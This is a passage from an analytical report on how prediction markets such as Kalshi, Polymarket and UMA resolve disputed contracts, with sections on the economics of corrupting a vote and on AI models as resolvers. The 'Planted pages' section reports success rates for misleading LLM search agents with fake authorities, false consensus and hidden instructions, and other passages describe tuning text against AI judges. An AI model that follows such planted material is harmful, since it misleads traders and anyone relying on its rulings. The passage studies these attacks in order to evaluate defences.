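At least two proposed class actions followed. *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with ‘Death Carveout’* (2026) describes *Risch v. KalshiEX*, filed in California on March 5. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026) alleges that Kalshi marketed the contract to retail users as a straightforward bet on whether Khamenei would leave office. It seeks damages, restitution and a court order.

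The wording supports Kalshi's ruling, since the clause covered exactly what happened. The complaints about the title and marketing are stronger. Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media for days, yet the contract would not pay $1 if the ruler died, which was the most obvious way for an 86-year-old to leave office. Metaculus's guidelines warn against titles that give a mistaken impression of how a question might resolve.

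The law does not seem to have required Kalshi's approach either. Gemini, another exchange under CFTC supervision, had contracts on whether Khamenei would *remain* supreme leader, and it resolved them "no" after his death. PredictIt, which operates under a CFTC exemption, had a market on whether he would leave office by May 1 and resolved it "yes".

### Correcting a mistake

In January 2026, Kalshi wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. The San Francisco 49ers won 12 games, but people who had bet on more than 10.5 wins got back only their stake. According to Shepstone, Kalshi paid them the full $1 per contract after a report by the journalist Dustin Gouker drew more than a million views.

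One advantage of having a company as resolver is that it can admit a mistake and pay the right people from its own funds, even after settlement. UMA's voters have no procedure for reopening a ruling, and Polymarket refused to give refunds after the Ukraine mineral deal ruling.

But the correction came only after publicity, which most traders can't count on. Shepstone also describes a 2025 market on the Oscars' television audience in which traders said Kalshi had paid the wrong side. Kalshi maintained that its ruling was correct, and the traders had nowhere to take their complaint except its Discord server.

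### Conflicting orders over the same trades

A company that can correct its rulings can also be ordered to change them. On June 29, 2026, a Michigan state court temporarily barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts in the state. The court later ordered Kalshi to cancel certain trades Michigan residents had already made and refund the money.

On July 12, Kalshi proposed a compromise in which it would sell the residents' positions at the market price and cover any losses from its own funds. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked the plan and directed Kalshi to honour the trades as usual. The CFTC argued that state courts have no power to unwind such trades, and that traders would lose confidence if a court could cancel a bet a week or a year later.

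Kalshi was therefore under one order to cancel the trades and another to fulfil them. Nobody was trying to get a false answer, and both bodies acted openly. But the case shows how easily an authority that can be identified and located can come under pressure. A government that wanted a particular ruling could apply the same kind of pressure, especially if it also supervised the company.

### Polymarket's delegation and reserve powers

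Polymarket ruled on disputes itself until 2022, when it delegated them to UMA. According to Chepkova, this strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The choice was therefore partly a legal strategy, and does not show that Polymarket thought UMA's token holders would give better answers.

Polymarket also kept some control over its international markets. Its contracts have included ways for an administrator to pause a question, reset it or enter the result by hand. Nechepurenko cautions that a manual function in the code does not prove that anyone has used it.

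The blockchain record suggests that manual rulings are rare. In Nechepurenko's data, only 314 proposals, or 0.2%, had not settled through UMA's oracle when the records ended, and many of those were probably still pending. This count is only a rough guide because it would miss cases where an administrator acted before anyone proposed an answer or overrode a settled answer.

Polymarket more often influences rulings through clarifications. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, traders expected a market on a US invasion to pay "yes". Polymarket said the operation did not meet the contract's definition, which required an intention to establish control over territory, and the market resolved "no". Shepstone cites an analysis claiming that UMA has never overturned a Polymarket clarification. The mineral deal ruling contradicts this, but voters usually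 seem to follow the company.

### Central and dispersed resolvers compared

| | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket's international exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a contested ruling | No stated limit | 24 hours once a committee review starts | Usually four to six days |
| Safeguard against self-interest | Authors cannot resolve public questions | Committee members with an interest must abstain | No ban on voting with a bet |
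| Correction after a ruling | Administrators can change it | At the company's discretion | No second vote; refunds at Polymarket's discretion |
| Who answers for it in court | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket, perhaps; most voters are anonymous |
| Where pressure could work | Administrators | Staff, committee, courts and regulator | Large token holders and Polymarket's clarifications |

Kalshi is faster. Kota also credits it with clear accountability, but argues that central review does not scale to thousands of simultaneous markets. That objection applies mainly to unusual cases, since staff can automate the settlement of routine markets, such as those on football scores.

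Neither approach always produces consistent rulings. Traders can't always predict whether Polymarket's markets will follow the letter of a rule or its spirit, and Kalshi first refunded the 49ers bets and then paid them in full. Different resolvers can also disagree about the same event. Suppose a trader had bought "yes" on Cardi B for 30 cents on Kalshi and "no" for 65 cents on Polymarket, expecting one of them to pay a dollar. Kalshi paid 26 cents and Polymarket's "no" paid nothing, so the trader would have lost 69 of the 95 cents they spent.

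Conflicts of interest are harder to compare. Kalshi's committee members, unlike UMA's voters, can't rule on a market in which they have a stake. But the company itself writes the rules, earns trading fees, lets an affiliate trade on its exchange and decides who won. Massachusetts' attorney general objected in a complaint that the whole process takes place inside Kalshi. The company also has reasons to avoid lawsuits and keep its regulator satisfied, which could affect its rulings even if nobody involved has a bet.

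The best argument for a named authority is that someone has to answer for the decision. Kalshi's chief executive had to defend the Khamenei ruling in public, and the company may have to defend it in court. Polymarket delegated the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale to UMA's voters and was still sued, but the voters did not have to explain themselves. UMA publishes how each wallet voted but not why, while Kalshi does not publish how its committee members voted.

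The case for a dispersed resolver is that there is no single person to bribe, threaten or command. Two members make a majority on Kalshi's committee, and a court knows where to send an order. With thousands of independent voters, an attacker would have to reach many people whose names and addresses are unknown.

UMA provides much less of this protection than its design suggests because its voting power is concentrated. An attacker may need to persuade only a few people, who face little risk of being sued. Their anonymity still makes them harder to threaten or serve with a court order, but it also makes bribes harder to detect.

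A named authority therefore looks better for routine questions and honest mistakes, if traders can demand a review and someone outside the company conducts it. Kalshi currently offers neither. A dispersed vote makes more sense when pressure is likely to come from a government or the company itself, but only if the voters are numerous and independent.

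## Working out whether corrupting the result would pay

A group of voters considering a false answer can compare what it would earn them with what it would cost them. Oracle designers call these the *profit from corruption* and the *cost of corruption*. Liu and colleagues turn the comparison into a test that a disputed market must pass before anyone votes on it. The market passes only if every coalition that could force a false result stands to lose at least as much as it would gain.

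### The required stake

The test uses three quantities. The *gain* is the most that anyone could make from a false result, and Liu and colleagues estimate it from open interest, because the wrong side can't collect more than the pot holds. The *corruption threshold* is the share of the voting stake that an attacker must control, which is 65% at UMA. The *required stake* is the amount that voters must put at risk:

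required stake = gain / corruption threshold

If a false ruling would gain an attacker $7 million and the threshold is 65%, voters must commit about $10.8 million to keep the attack from being profitable. The attacker would then need 65% of that, or $7 million, which equals the gain. If voters committed only $8 million, an attacker could control the vote with $5.2 million, lose all of it and still come out $1.8 million ahead.

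UMA's original design applied a similar rule to its whole system. As UMA describes it, every contract that relied on the oracle would report the most an attacker could make from it, and the participating tokens had to be worth more than twice the total, which is the same formula with a threshold of 50%. Like Augur's security condition, this required the token to gain value as the money at stake grew. If the tokens' value came too close to the minimum, UMA could raise its fees and use the proceeds to buy and destroy tokens to support the price. But token holders had to monitor the two totals by hand.

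### Why the same stake can't count twice

UMA's voters use the same tokens in every dispute, and several disputes are often open at once, so a voter could vote dishonestly in more than one of them and lose the tokens only once.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a voter with a stake of 1 and two markets that each require a stake of 3/5. The voter has enough for either market alone but not for both, which together require 6/5.

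An attacker could exploit such a gap. Suppose 100 voters hold equal shares of $1 million and commit all of it to two markets that each require $600,000. At a 65% threshold, a false result in either market is worth $390,000. Sixty-five voters can decide both votes. If they corrupt one market, they gain $390,000 and lose $650,000. If they corrupt both, they gain $780,000 and lose the same $650,000.

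The proposed protocol prevents this by dividing each market's required stake among its voters, in proportion to what they have committed. A voter's shares across all markets may not add up to more than their stake. In the example, each voter would be responsible for $6,000 in each market. The total of $12,000 exceeds their $10,000 stake, so the protocol would postpone one of the votes.

Voters can still commit the same tokens to several markets if other voters cover part of the amount required. Suppose a voter with $1 million commits $600,000 to each of two markets, and another voter adds $1 million to the second. The first voter is responsible for $600,000 in the first market and $225,000 in the second, and the total of $825,000 is within the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that if every market and every voter passes these checks, no coalition can profit, whichever combination of markets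 it attacks.

### Paying voters to check the evidence

Stake protects a market only if the stake's owners take part, and checking the evidence takes time, so the protocol combines the test with a reward and a later review.

1. Someone proposes an answer and others can challenge it, as on Polymarket now.
2. For each disputed market, the protocol estimates the gain, calculates the required stake and announces a reward.
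3. Voters decide how much to commit to each market. A market that attracts too little waits for a later round. One that requires more than all the voters own goes straight to a trusted reviewer.
4. The vote settles the market and winning traders can collect immediately, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked.
5. While it is locked, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the ruling was false, the voters who supported it lose their stake and their reward, and the money compensates the traders they harmed. The payout itself stands.

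Voters share a fixed reward pool in proportion to their stakes, which can cost much less than paying a set rate per dollar staked. Suppose a small market requires $10 of stake. Dana has staked $100 and needs 90 cents to cover the work of checking, while Eli has staked $1,000 and needs $5. The lowest rate that attracts either of them is half a cent per dollar, which attracts Eli and costs $5. A fixed pool of $1 attracts only Dana, because Eli needs more than the whole pool.

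Finding exactly which voters would take part is computationally hard even for one market, so Liu and colleagues use a shortcut. They rank voters by the cost of checking per dollar of stake and add each one who would still break even. They then search for the smallest pool that attracts enough stake.

### The design applied to past disputes

Liu and colleagues ran a simulation on 3,029 Polymarket markets disputed before June 2026. They used each market's open interest at the time of the dispute as the gain, and the dollar value of UMA's stakes at that time as the money available. Nobody knows what voters spend on checking evidence, so they ran the simulation with three average costs, which were 20 cents for a check by an AI agent, $1 for about five minutes of human work and $4 for about 20 minutes.

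In 24 markets, the required stake exceeded the total UMA's voters had staked. A coalition with 65% of the stake could have lost every token there and still profited. These markets make up only 0.8% of the sample, but they offered an attacker the most to gain relative to the stake.

The rewards were small for the remaining markets. The table also shows a version that groups the markets into 401 batches based on UMA's actual voting rounds and sets rewards more cautiously.

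| Average cost of a check | Reward sufficient for 99% of markets, taken one at a time | Reward sufficient for 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | About $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | About $1,000 |
| $4 | About $480 | About $4,010 |

A single forfeited $750 bond would therefore cover the reward in 99% of markets considered individually. The batch figures are more realistic, since 324 of the 401 batches contained more than one market, but they are still small compared with the sums at stake.

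The rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply the whole required stake. This saves money but leaves the decision to very few people, so the threat of review provides almost all the protection. The simulation also leaves out the cost of locking up stake and the risk of an unfair penalty. A wrong vote at UMA costs 0.1% of a voter's stake, but here it could cost everything committed to the market. If someone commits $1 million and believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reviewer will wrongly take it, their expected loss is $1,000, which is more than the whole reward in most markets.

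A low token price is a more immediate problem. CoinGecko values all the UMA in circulation at about $24 million, or roughly 26 cents per token. The $10.8 million in the first example would be 44% of that. If holders have staked 20 million tokens, their stake is worth about $5.2 million, which is enough to deter an attacker who could gain up to $3.4 million across all the disputes open at one time.

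### If the reviewer is wrong or corrupt

The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false ruling and that the reviewer always decides correctly. If false rulings lead to a penalty only some of the time, the required stake rises. With a 50% chance of a penalty, a $7 million gain would require a stake of about $21.5 million instead of $10.8 million.

Anyone who bribes the voters has to make up for the stake those voters would lose, so bribery alone does not defeat the design. Bribing the reviewer could be much cheaper. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for AI agents, considers a single evaluator who is chosen by an interested party and has posted no bond. A bribe has to replace only the income the evaluator expects from future work. If that is $50,000, a bribe of about $50,000 is enough whether the market holds $100,000 or $100 million. The survey's alternative is a randomly drawn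 committee whose members post bonds. If 16 members must approve a result and punishment is certain, each must post more than $437,500 to protect against a $7 million gain.

A corrupt reviewer could also be worse than no reviewer, because the reviewer could take the stakes of people who voted honestly. Even with an honest reviewer, voters who expect an appeal have reason to predict the reviewer's opinion instead of forming their own.

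*UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0*, which introduced UMA's current system, included emergency proposals that can bypass the token vote. But overriding a vote does not necessarily punish the people who corrupted it, and whoever holds the power to override faces the same pressures as Kalshi's staff.

### Gains that open interest misses

Open interest can grow after a dispute begins. In the Iranian missile strike market, most of the betting came while the outcome was in dispute, so a required stake based on open interest before the dispute could have been far too low. Suspending trading during a dispute would fix this.

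People can also bet on the same ruling elsewhere. UMA's *Known Issues* uses the term "parasitic usage" for outside contracts that rely on UMA's answers without registering. These contracts increase what an attacker could gain, but UMA's total doesn't include them. The document suggests disguising the answers so that outside contracts can't rely on them. Suppose Alice and Bob have a $100 contract that should pay each of them $50. If a friend secretly adds $50 for Alice, outsiders see her receive $100 of a $150 pot and infer the wrong result. This could work for a private contract whose terms allow a range of payouts, but not for Polymarket, where everyone has to know which side won.

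Some attackers don't need to make money. A government might want a market to record that its candidate won an election, or a rival exchange might want to embarrass Polymarket. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, cite earlier work on protest attacks and others with outside motives. They argue that protecting an open system only against people seeking a profit inside it doesn't make it safe, because anyone can join anonymously and may have something to gain elsewhere. Their argument doesn't apply where participants are identified and can be sued.

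### When there is no right answer to defend

The test also requires a single right answer. Disputes over premature proposals usually have one, but some of the largest disputes do not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for voting "incorrectly" has no clear meaning when the rules support several readings, and cite the disputes over Strategy's bitcoin sale and Zelenskyy's suit as examples.

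In such a case, the reviewer would be taking money from voters over a difference of opinion. Cautious voters would stay away, and a market that needed their stake might never reach a vote. The simulation doesn't capture this problem because it treats every disputed market as having a right answer. Its finding that modest rewards are enough to attract voters in 99% of admitted markets therefore doesn't show how many disputes the protocol could settle fairly.

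### Why UMA's penalty does not touch a corrupt majority

UMA slashes only the losing side, so a corrupt majority profits from the penalty. If a coalition uses 13 million of 20 million staked tokens to choose a false answer, it receives 7,000 tokens taken from the other holders.

UMA's main reply is that the coalition would destroy the value of its own tokens. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) describes the price of truth as "exactly the cost of corruption". The seven-day wait to withdraw stake supports this defence by stopping attackers from selling staked tokens before the market reacts. The table shows what a coalition with 13 million tokens would lose at a starting price of 26 cents.

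| Fall in UMA's price after a false ruling | Coalition's loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.4 million |
| 50% | $1.7 million |
| 10% | $340,000 |
| 1% | $34,000 |

The defence therefore depends on a price fall that nobody can predict. cryptonewz (2025) reports that the largest winner in the Ukraine mineral deal market made just over $55,000, and that one account linked to the disputed vote held over 1.3 million tokens, which would have cost more than $2 million to buy. A price fall of only 3% would have cost that account more than the largest winner made. The account had also begun buying tokens more than a year earlier. Both points count against the theory that someone bought the tokens just to corrupt this market. But one trader can spread profits over several wallets, and a holder who expected the price to recover had much less to lose.

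An attacker can also bet on the price fall. Ford and Böhme describe one who first sells the token short, taking a position that gains value if the price drops, and then breaks the system. CoinGecko lists about $3.1 million of open positions in UMA futures. Someone who held the whole short side would recover most of the $3.4 million in the table's first row. Nobody could realistically build a position that large unnoticed, but even a smaller one would lower the cost of an attack.

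A collapse in the token's price also hurts honest and dishonest holders equally, which makes it a poor defence against bribery. a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* compares such a collapse with a penalty that falls only on those who took part. The table shows the comparison for someone with $10,000 of tokens whose own vote won't change the result.

| If the attack succeeds | Every token becomes worthless | Only dishonest voters lose their stake |
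|---|---|---|
| Voter refused the bribe | $0 | $10,000 |
| Voter took the bribe | The bribe | The bribe |

If voters expect the attack to succeed, a bribe of $1 is enough in the first case, while the second requires more than $10,000. A post on Polkadot's forum, *DAP staking changes significantly reduced Polkadot's security*, cites a 2024 paper by Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias that reached a similar result. In their model, the more value an attack destroys, the less it costs to keep everyone bribed.

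UMA itself calculates that an attacker might have to offer a bribe of only twice the normal voting reward. It says token holders could respond to any bribe by voting to raise the reward, but they would have to do so before the disputed vote ended, and the attacker could raise the bribe too.

UMA's large holders have more reason than small ones to refuse a bribe, but an attacker would need to bribe only a few of them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, found that the top 13 wallets controlled more than 65% of UMA's votes, enough to pass an answer. It also describes a possible spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next attack cheaper.

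### Estimating a market's exposure

The same steps work for any market that a token vote can settle. The example is an imaginary market with $2 million of open interest. UMA's voters, who have staked a total of 20 million tokens worth 26 cents each, decide the outcome.

1. Check that the rules give one right answer. If informed people could honestly rule either way, the calculation cannot show whether the market is safe.
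2. Start with open interest, not trading volume, and allow for growth before the vote ends. Here it might reach $3 million.
3. Add what people could win elsewhere, including on exchanges that would follow the ruling and through bets against the oracle's token. Suppose this comes to $500,000.
4. Add the other disputes that the same stake is protecting. If they are worth $1 million, the total gain is $4.5 million.
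5. Divide by the corruption threshold. At 65%, the required stake is $6.9 million, but the voters have staked only $5.2 million, so the market fails the test even if a reviewer would take every dishonest voter's tokens.
6. Work out what a successful coalition would actually lose. If there is no reviewer and the token's price would fall by 10%, its 13 million tokens would lose $340,000, or less than a tenth of the gain.
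7. Look for a cheaper route, such as bribing a reviewer, tampering with the source or influencing a clarification. The cheapest one sets the real cost of corruption.
8. List anyone who would want a false result for political reasons or to damage the platform. The potential loss may not deter them, even if the market passes every other step.

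## Using AI models to resolve questions

A language model doesn't hold tokens or place bets, so a trader can't bribe it, and it can check a question for less than a cent. But it can misread the evidence, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

### From the rule to an answer

An AI resolver typically works in five steps.

1. *Read the rule.* The model receives the question, its resolution criteria and its deadline.
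2. *Retrieve dated evidence.* Software searches for sources and keeps those from the right period. In Kota's experiment, the models saw up to ten sources per question, published no later than a day after the resolution date.
3. *Answer.* The model applies the rule to the evidence and explains its reasoning. Some systems allow only "yes" or "no", while others also allow "too early" or an annulment.
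4. *State confidence.* The model gives a number between 0 and 1.
5. *Escalate if unsure.* If confidence is low, or several models disagree, the question goes to a person.

Resolving a question should be easier than forecasting because the event is over, but the model still has to decide how to interpret missing evidence. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500, an index of US shares, would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered "no" because no source reported such a rise. They had no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

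### Agreement with UMA

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They had each model search the web and answer three times, then compared its majority answer with the final resolution.

| Model | Agreement with the final resolution | Markets where its answers were "very stable" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
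| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Many of the disputed markets may have been easy, which would make the best score less impressive. The study included any resolved market with at least one dispute, and the typical history it gives is a single dispute followed by a second proposal that settled the market without a vote. Many of the 259 markets may therefore have been disputed because an answer was proposed too early, and the right answer later became obvious. Wen and colleagues also don't report how a simple rule such as "always answer no" would have scored.

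Agreement with UMA is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because UMA's rulings are contested and some of its voters had bets on the result. In the Ukraine mineral deal market, a model that correctly found no deal would have counted as wrong. If 5% of the final resolutions were wrong, the best model's true accuracy could be from about 85% to 95%.

The models may also have found the result online. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but their searches could still return later pages. Even a search engine's date filter doesn't reliably exclude such pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions and found that for 41% of them, at least one page gave away the answer.

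Even with a strict date limit, a model could see market odds that reveal how a vote is going before it ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem in forecasting tests, where a model can copy the market's probability. A fairer test would give the models a saved set of sources without odds or rulings and compare their answers with those of independent experts.

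Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict, from the rules and dates alone, which markets would be disputed. Half of the 1,098 test markets had been disputed, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% and GPT-4o only 40%. The researchers conclude that disputes depend mainly on later events and conflicting reports. That is plausible for disputes over premature proposals, but GPT-4o's score is too far below 50% to be due to chance. Reversing its answers would have given 60%, so the text probably contains some useful signals that GPT-4o misinterpreted.

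### Three models that make the same mistakes

Kota's three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the thesis calls GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. All three are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. On the 1,189 Kalshi questions, the best single model scored 82.42%, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence scored 83.43%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 79.4% of political ones, but only 58% of those about companies. Always answering "no" would have scored 59% on the full set.

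Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. In Kota's test, however, a simple majority vote scored only 82.93%, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

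Part of the reason is that all three models read the same sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered "no". Separate searches might have prevented that error, but they would not prevent errors that occur because the models tend to interpret things the same way.

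Kota also tried a version in which each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer. This version scored about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. The thesis's figures don't support that explanation. The three models together gave about 220 fewer correct answers in this version than they did alone, but they changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Almost all of the drop therefore occurred before the debate began, perhaps because this version used different prompts. The result is weak evidence that debate itself lowers accuracy.

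### A test with stronger models

The forecasting company FutureSearch tested newer models in January 2026. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used three research agents based on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve 1,499 questions. If the three disagreed, a fourth agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the question.

An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an accuracy of about 95%, with a plausible error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%. This check measures accuracy better than agreement with UMA does, because a person compared each answer with the evidence.

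However, the questions were unusually clear. AI agents had written 14,073 candidates, and the system kept only those that other agents rated highly for quality, clarity and ease of automatic resolution. The 95% figure is therefore little evidence of how well AI models would resolve disputes over words such as "permanent".

The models also tended not to annul questions that had no valid answer. The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulment, but the system had annulled only one. Across the whole set, the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that these agents tended to accept search summaries without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

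### When to ask a person

A resolver that makes more mistakes can still be useful if it identifies the questions it is likely to get wrong. Kota grouped the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority answer correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and confident | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
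| Unanimous but less confident | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split | 211 | 57.82% | 89 |

If the system had settled only the first group, it would have handled 47% of the questions and left the other 626, which included 191 of the 203 errors, to a person. The expert in the FutureSearch test averaged 13 minutes per question. At that speed, reviewing the 626 questions would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for all 1,189.

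The 97.87% figure may be too high, since Kota chose the cutoff after seeing the results and tested it on the same questions. An operator should set the cutoff on one group of questions and test it on another. Stronger models would probably leave fewer questions for people to resolve. FutureSearch's three agents disagreed on only 9% of their questions, though these were also cleaner.

### AI resolvers in use

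UMA began running an AI system called the Optimistic Truth Bot alongside its human proposers in March 2025. One part of the bot sorts the questions (UMA, 2025). For sports scores and cryptocurrency prices, the bot writes a short program that gets the answer directly from a data provider. For other questions, it uses Perplexity, an AI search service. Another part, the "overseer", checks the answer and can send it back with a hint about what went wrong.

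The overseer also rejects an answer if Polymarket's odds put the opposite outcome at 85% or higher. This can catch a faulty data feed, but it also gives traders influence over the resolver. In the mineral deal market, for example, this check would have rejected a correct "no" once the odds of "yes" reached 85%. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "too early" and tries again five minutes later.

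UMA (2025) reported in June that the bot had been right in about 78% of more than 3,000 markets. Its accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices. UMA also gives a figure of 95%, which excludes markets that resolved 50-50 or "too early". As of July 2025, the bot only published recommendations and did not submit answers to the oracle.

Chainlink ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Its *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports 89.3% accuracy overall, 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. The model had trouble with dates and with counting events over time, such as how often Elon Musk had posted about a cryptocurrency in March. Kota points out that Chainlink did not exclude outcomes the model might have memorised in training. Chainlink says in *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* that it is now building an oracle for subjective questions that combines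 AI models, data providers and market orders. Using market orders, like UMA's price check, could let traders influence the answer.

At least one platform, Delphi, already uses AI models to settle its markets. Gensyn, a company that builds computing infrastructure for AI, launched it in April 2026. The person who creates a market chooses the model and writes its instructions before trading starts. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a guide to the test version, the creator must run the model within 24 hours of the market's close, paste in its output and select the outcome. If the creator misses the deadline, traders get refunds.

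This gives the creator a lot of control. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says creators keep a position in their own markets, so they can have a financial stake in the result. If they use a model hosted by an outside company, nobody else can reproduce its exact answer. A dishonest creator could run the model repeatedly and paste in only the answer they want. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time and each run is independent, there is a 64% chance of getting that answer at least once in 20 runs.

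Delphi also offers models that anyone can rerun to check the output. But these have no internet access, so the market's creator has to supply the evidence. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120. If the price is $107 but the creator enters a figure above $120, the model will answer "yes" and the check will confirm that the model ran correctly. A trader would have to look up the price to discover the error.

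### Planted pages

Tampering with a map or a sensor can mislead any resolver, but new pages can also mislead a model that searches the web. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put false pages among the top search results for questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and measured how often 13 models recommended the product the pages promoted.

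| Planted material | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions addressed to the model | 0.3% |
| One page that imitates an authority | 14.2% |
| Several sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority and other pages that cite it | 37.2% |

False agreement among sources worked much better than hidden commands, which is a concern for rules that rely on "a consensus of credible reporting". Adding different sources increased the attack's success rate, but repeating one source did not. The test assumed that the false pages would appear above the real coverage, which would be hard to achieve for a major event but easier for an obscure one with little coverage.

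The attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a separate test without false pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate software project in eight of ten cases. A resolver with this tendency might also reject a true report of a surprising event.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added invented news articles to the sources of AI forecasters. A single article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, while about 12% crossed it when the same forecaster ran again without the article. Attributing the article to a major news agency rather than an obscure site made almost no difference. The study tested small models on forecasting, so its figures probably overstate the risk for a strong model checking a past event.

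The study also suggests that escalating questions based on confidence may not catch this kind of attack. One forecaster put the chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent at 15%, then raised it to 95% after reading five invented articles. The false evidence had made it more confident, and several models reading the same pages could all become confident. Kota did not test planted evidence, so the 97.87% figure applies only when nobody is trying to mislead the models.

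Attackers can also tailor text to one model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that repeatedly adjusts text until an AI judge prefers it. Three methods for detecting such text missed between 40% and 100% of cases. Chen and colleagues did not tune their pages to each model, so a model that was never fooled in their test could still be fooled by a better-prepared attack.

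### Many voters and one model

A vote can depend on a single AI model even if every voter is human. UMA's voters are busy, and asking a chatbot is an obvious way to save time. UMA also rewards voters for matching each other, so they could choose a popular model's answer because they expect others to do the same.

Suppose eleven people have equal votes and each is right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98.8% of the time. If six of them copy the same model, which is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however careful the other five are. An attacker then needs to mislead one model instead of six people.

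Sealed voting doesn't prevent this, because voters can consult the same model without seeing each other's votes. Chainlink's *Nomos* page describes a hackathon project that would make the problem worse. It gives every human judge a recommendation from GPT-4o before the vote, and the same system can also cast a vote. A safer design would show judges the model's list of sources before they vote and its recommendation only afterward. Using different models would help less than it seems to, because Kota's models often made the same mistakes.

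### A fixed model or human judgement

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, argues for fixing the model and its instructions before trading begins. Traders could then study how the model rules and allow for its habits in their prices. Hall's view is that the model has to be predictable, not perfect. a16z crypto has a financial interest in the idea, since Gensyn lists it as an investor.

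A fixed model has advantages over UMA's voters. It has no bet on the result, can't issue a new interpretation because a large holder complains, and can be tested on hundreds of past disputes. But an attacker with the same model and instructions can also test false articles in private until one works, then place a bet and publish the article. Nobody can rehearse against a human panel as easily, and a suspicious person can phone a reporter to check whether an email is genuine.

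Choosing the model at random after trading ends would make rehearsal harder, but traders would know less about how the market would settle. Random selection would also do little to stop false evidence that fools most models.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes a compromise in which a fixed model gives the first answer and token holders can overturn it. Let *e* be the chance that the model is wrong and *t* the share of votes needed to overturn it. If the model is right, an attacker needs *t* of the votes to impose a false answer. If the model is wrong, the attacker needs only slightly more than 1 − *t* to block a correction. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of

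(1 − *e*)(1 − *t*) and *et*

This is lowest when *t* = 1 − *e*, so a more accurate model should be harder to overturn. The threshold could also vary with the model's confidence, if that confidence reliably predicts its accuracy. The table applies the rule to Kota's three groups.

| Models' answers | Votes needed to overturn | Votes needed to block a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and confident | 98% | 2% |
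| Unanimous but less confident | 75% | 25% |
| Split | 58% | 42% |

In the first row, someone who uses planted evidence to get a false answer past the models needs only about 2% of the votes to keep that answer in place. Gensyn's proof assumes that bets can't affect the model's error rate. Keeping the model and its instructions fixed stops it from responding to the bets directly, but bettors can still change what the model reads. Gensyn leaves that problem for later work.

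Some questions also require choosing which sources to follow, and a more accurate model would not settle that choice. Hall gives the example of Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A model told to follow official information would have ruled for Maduro, and one told to follow credible reporting might have ruled for the opposition. With a fixed model, the person who writes the instructions makes that choice before the election.

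## Training and judging AI systems by outcomes settled later

Sometimes no one can judge an AI model's advice when it is given. A company that asks a model whether to build a factory abroad may be unable to check the model's reasoning, but in a few years it will know whether the factory makes money. If developers can wait for such results, they can reward the model for giving correct advice rather than advice that only sounds correct.

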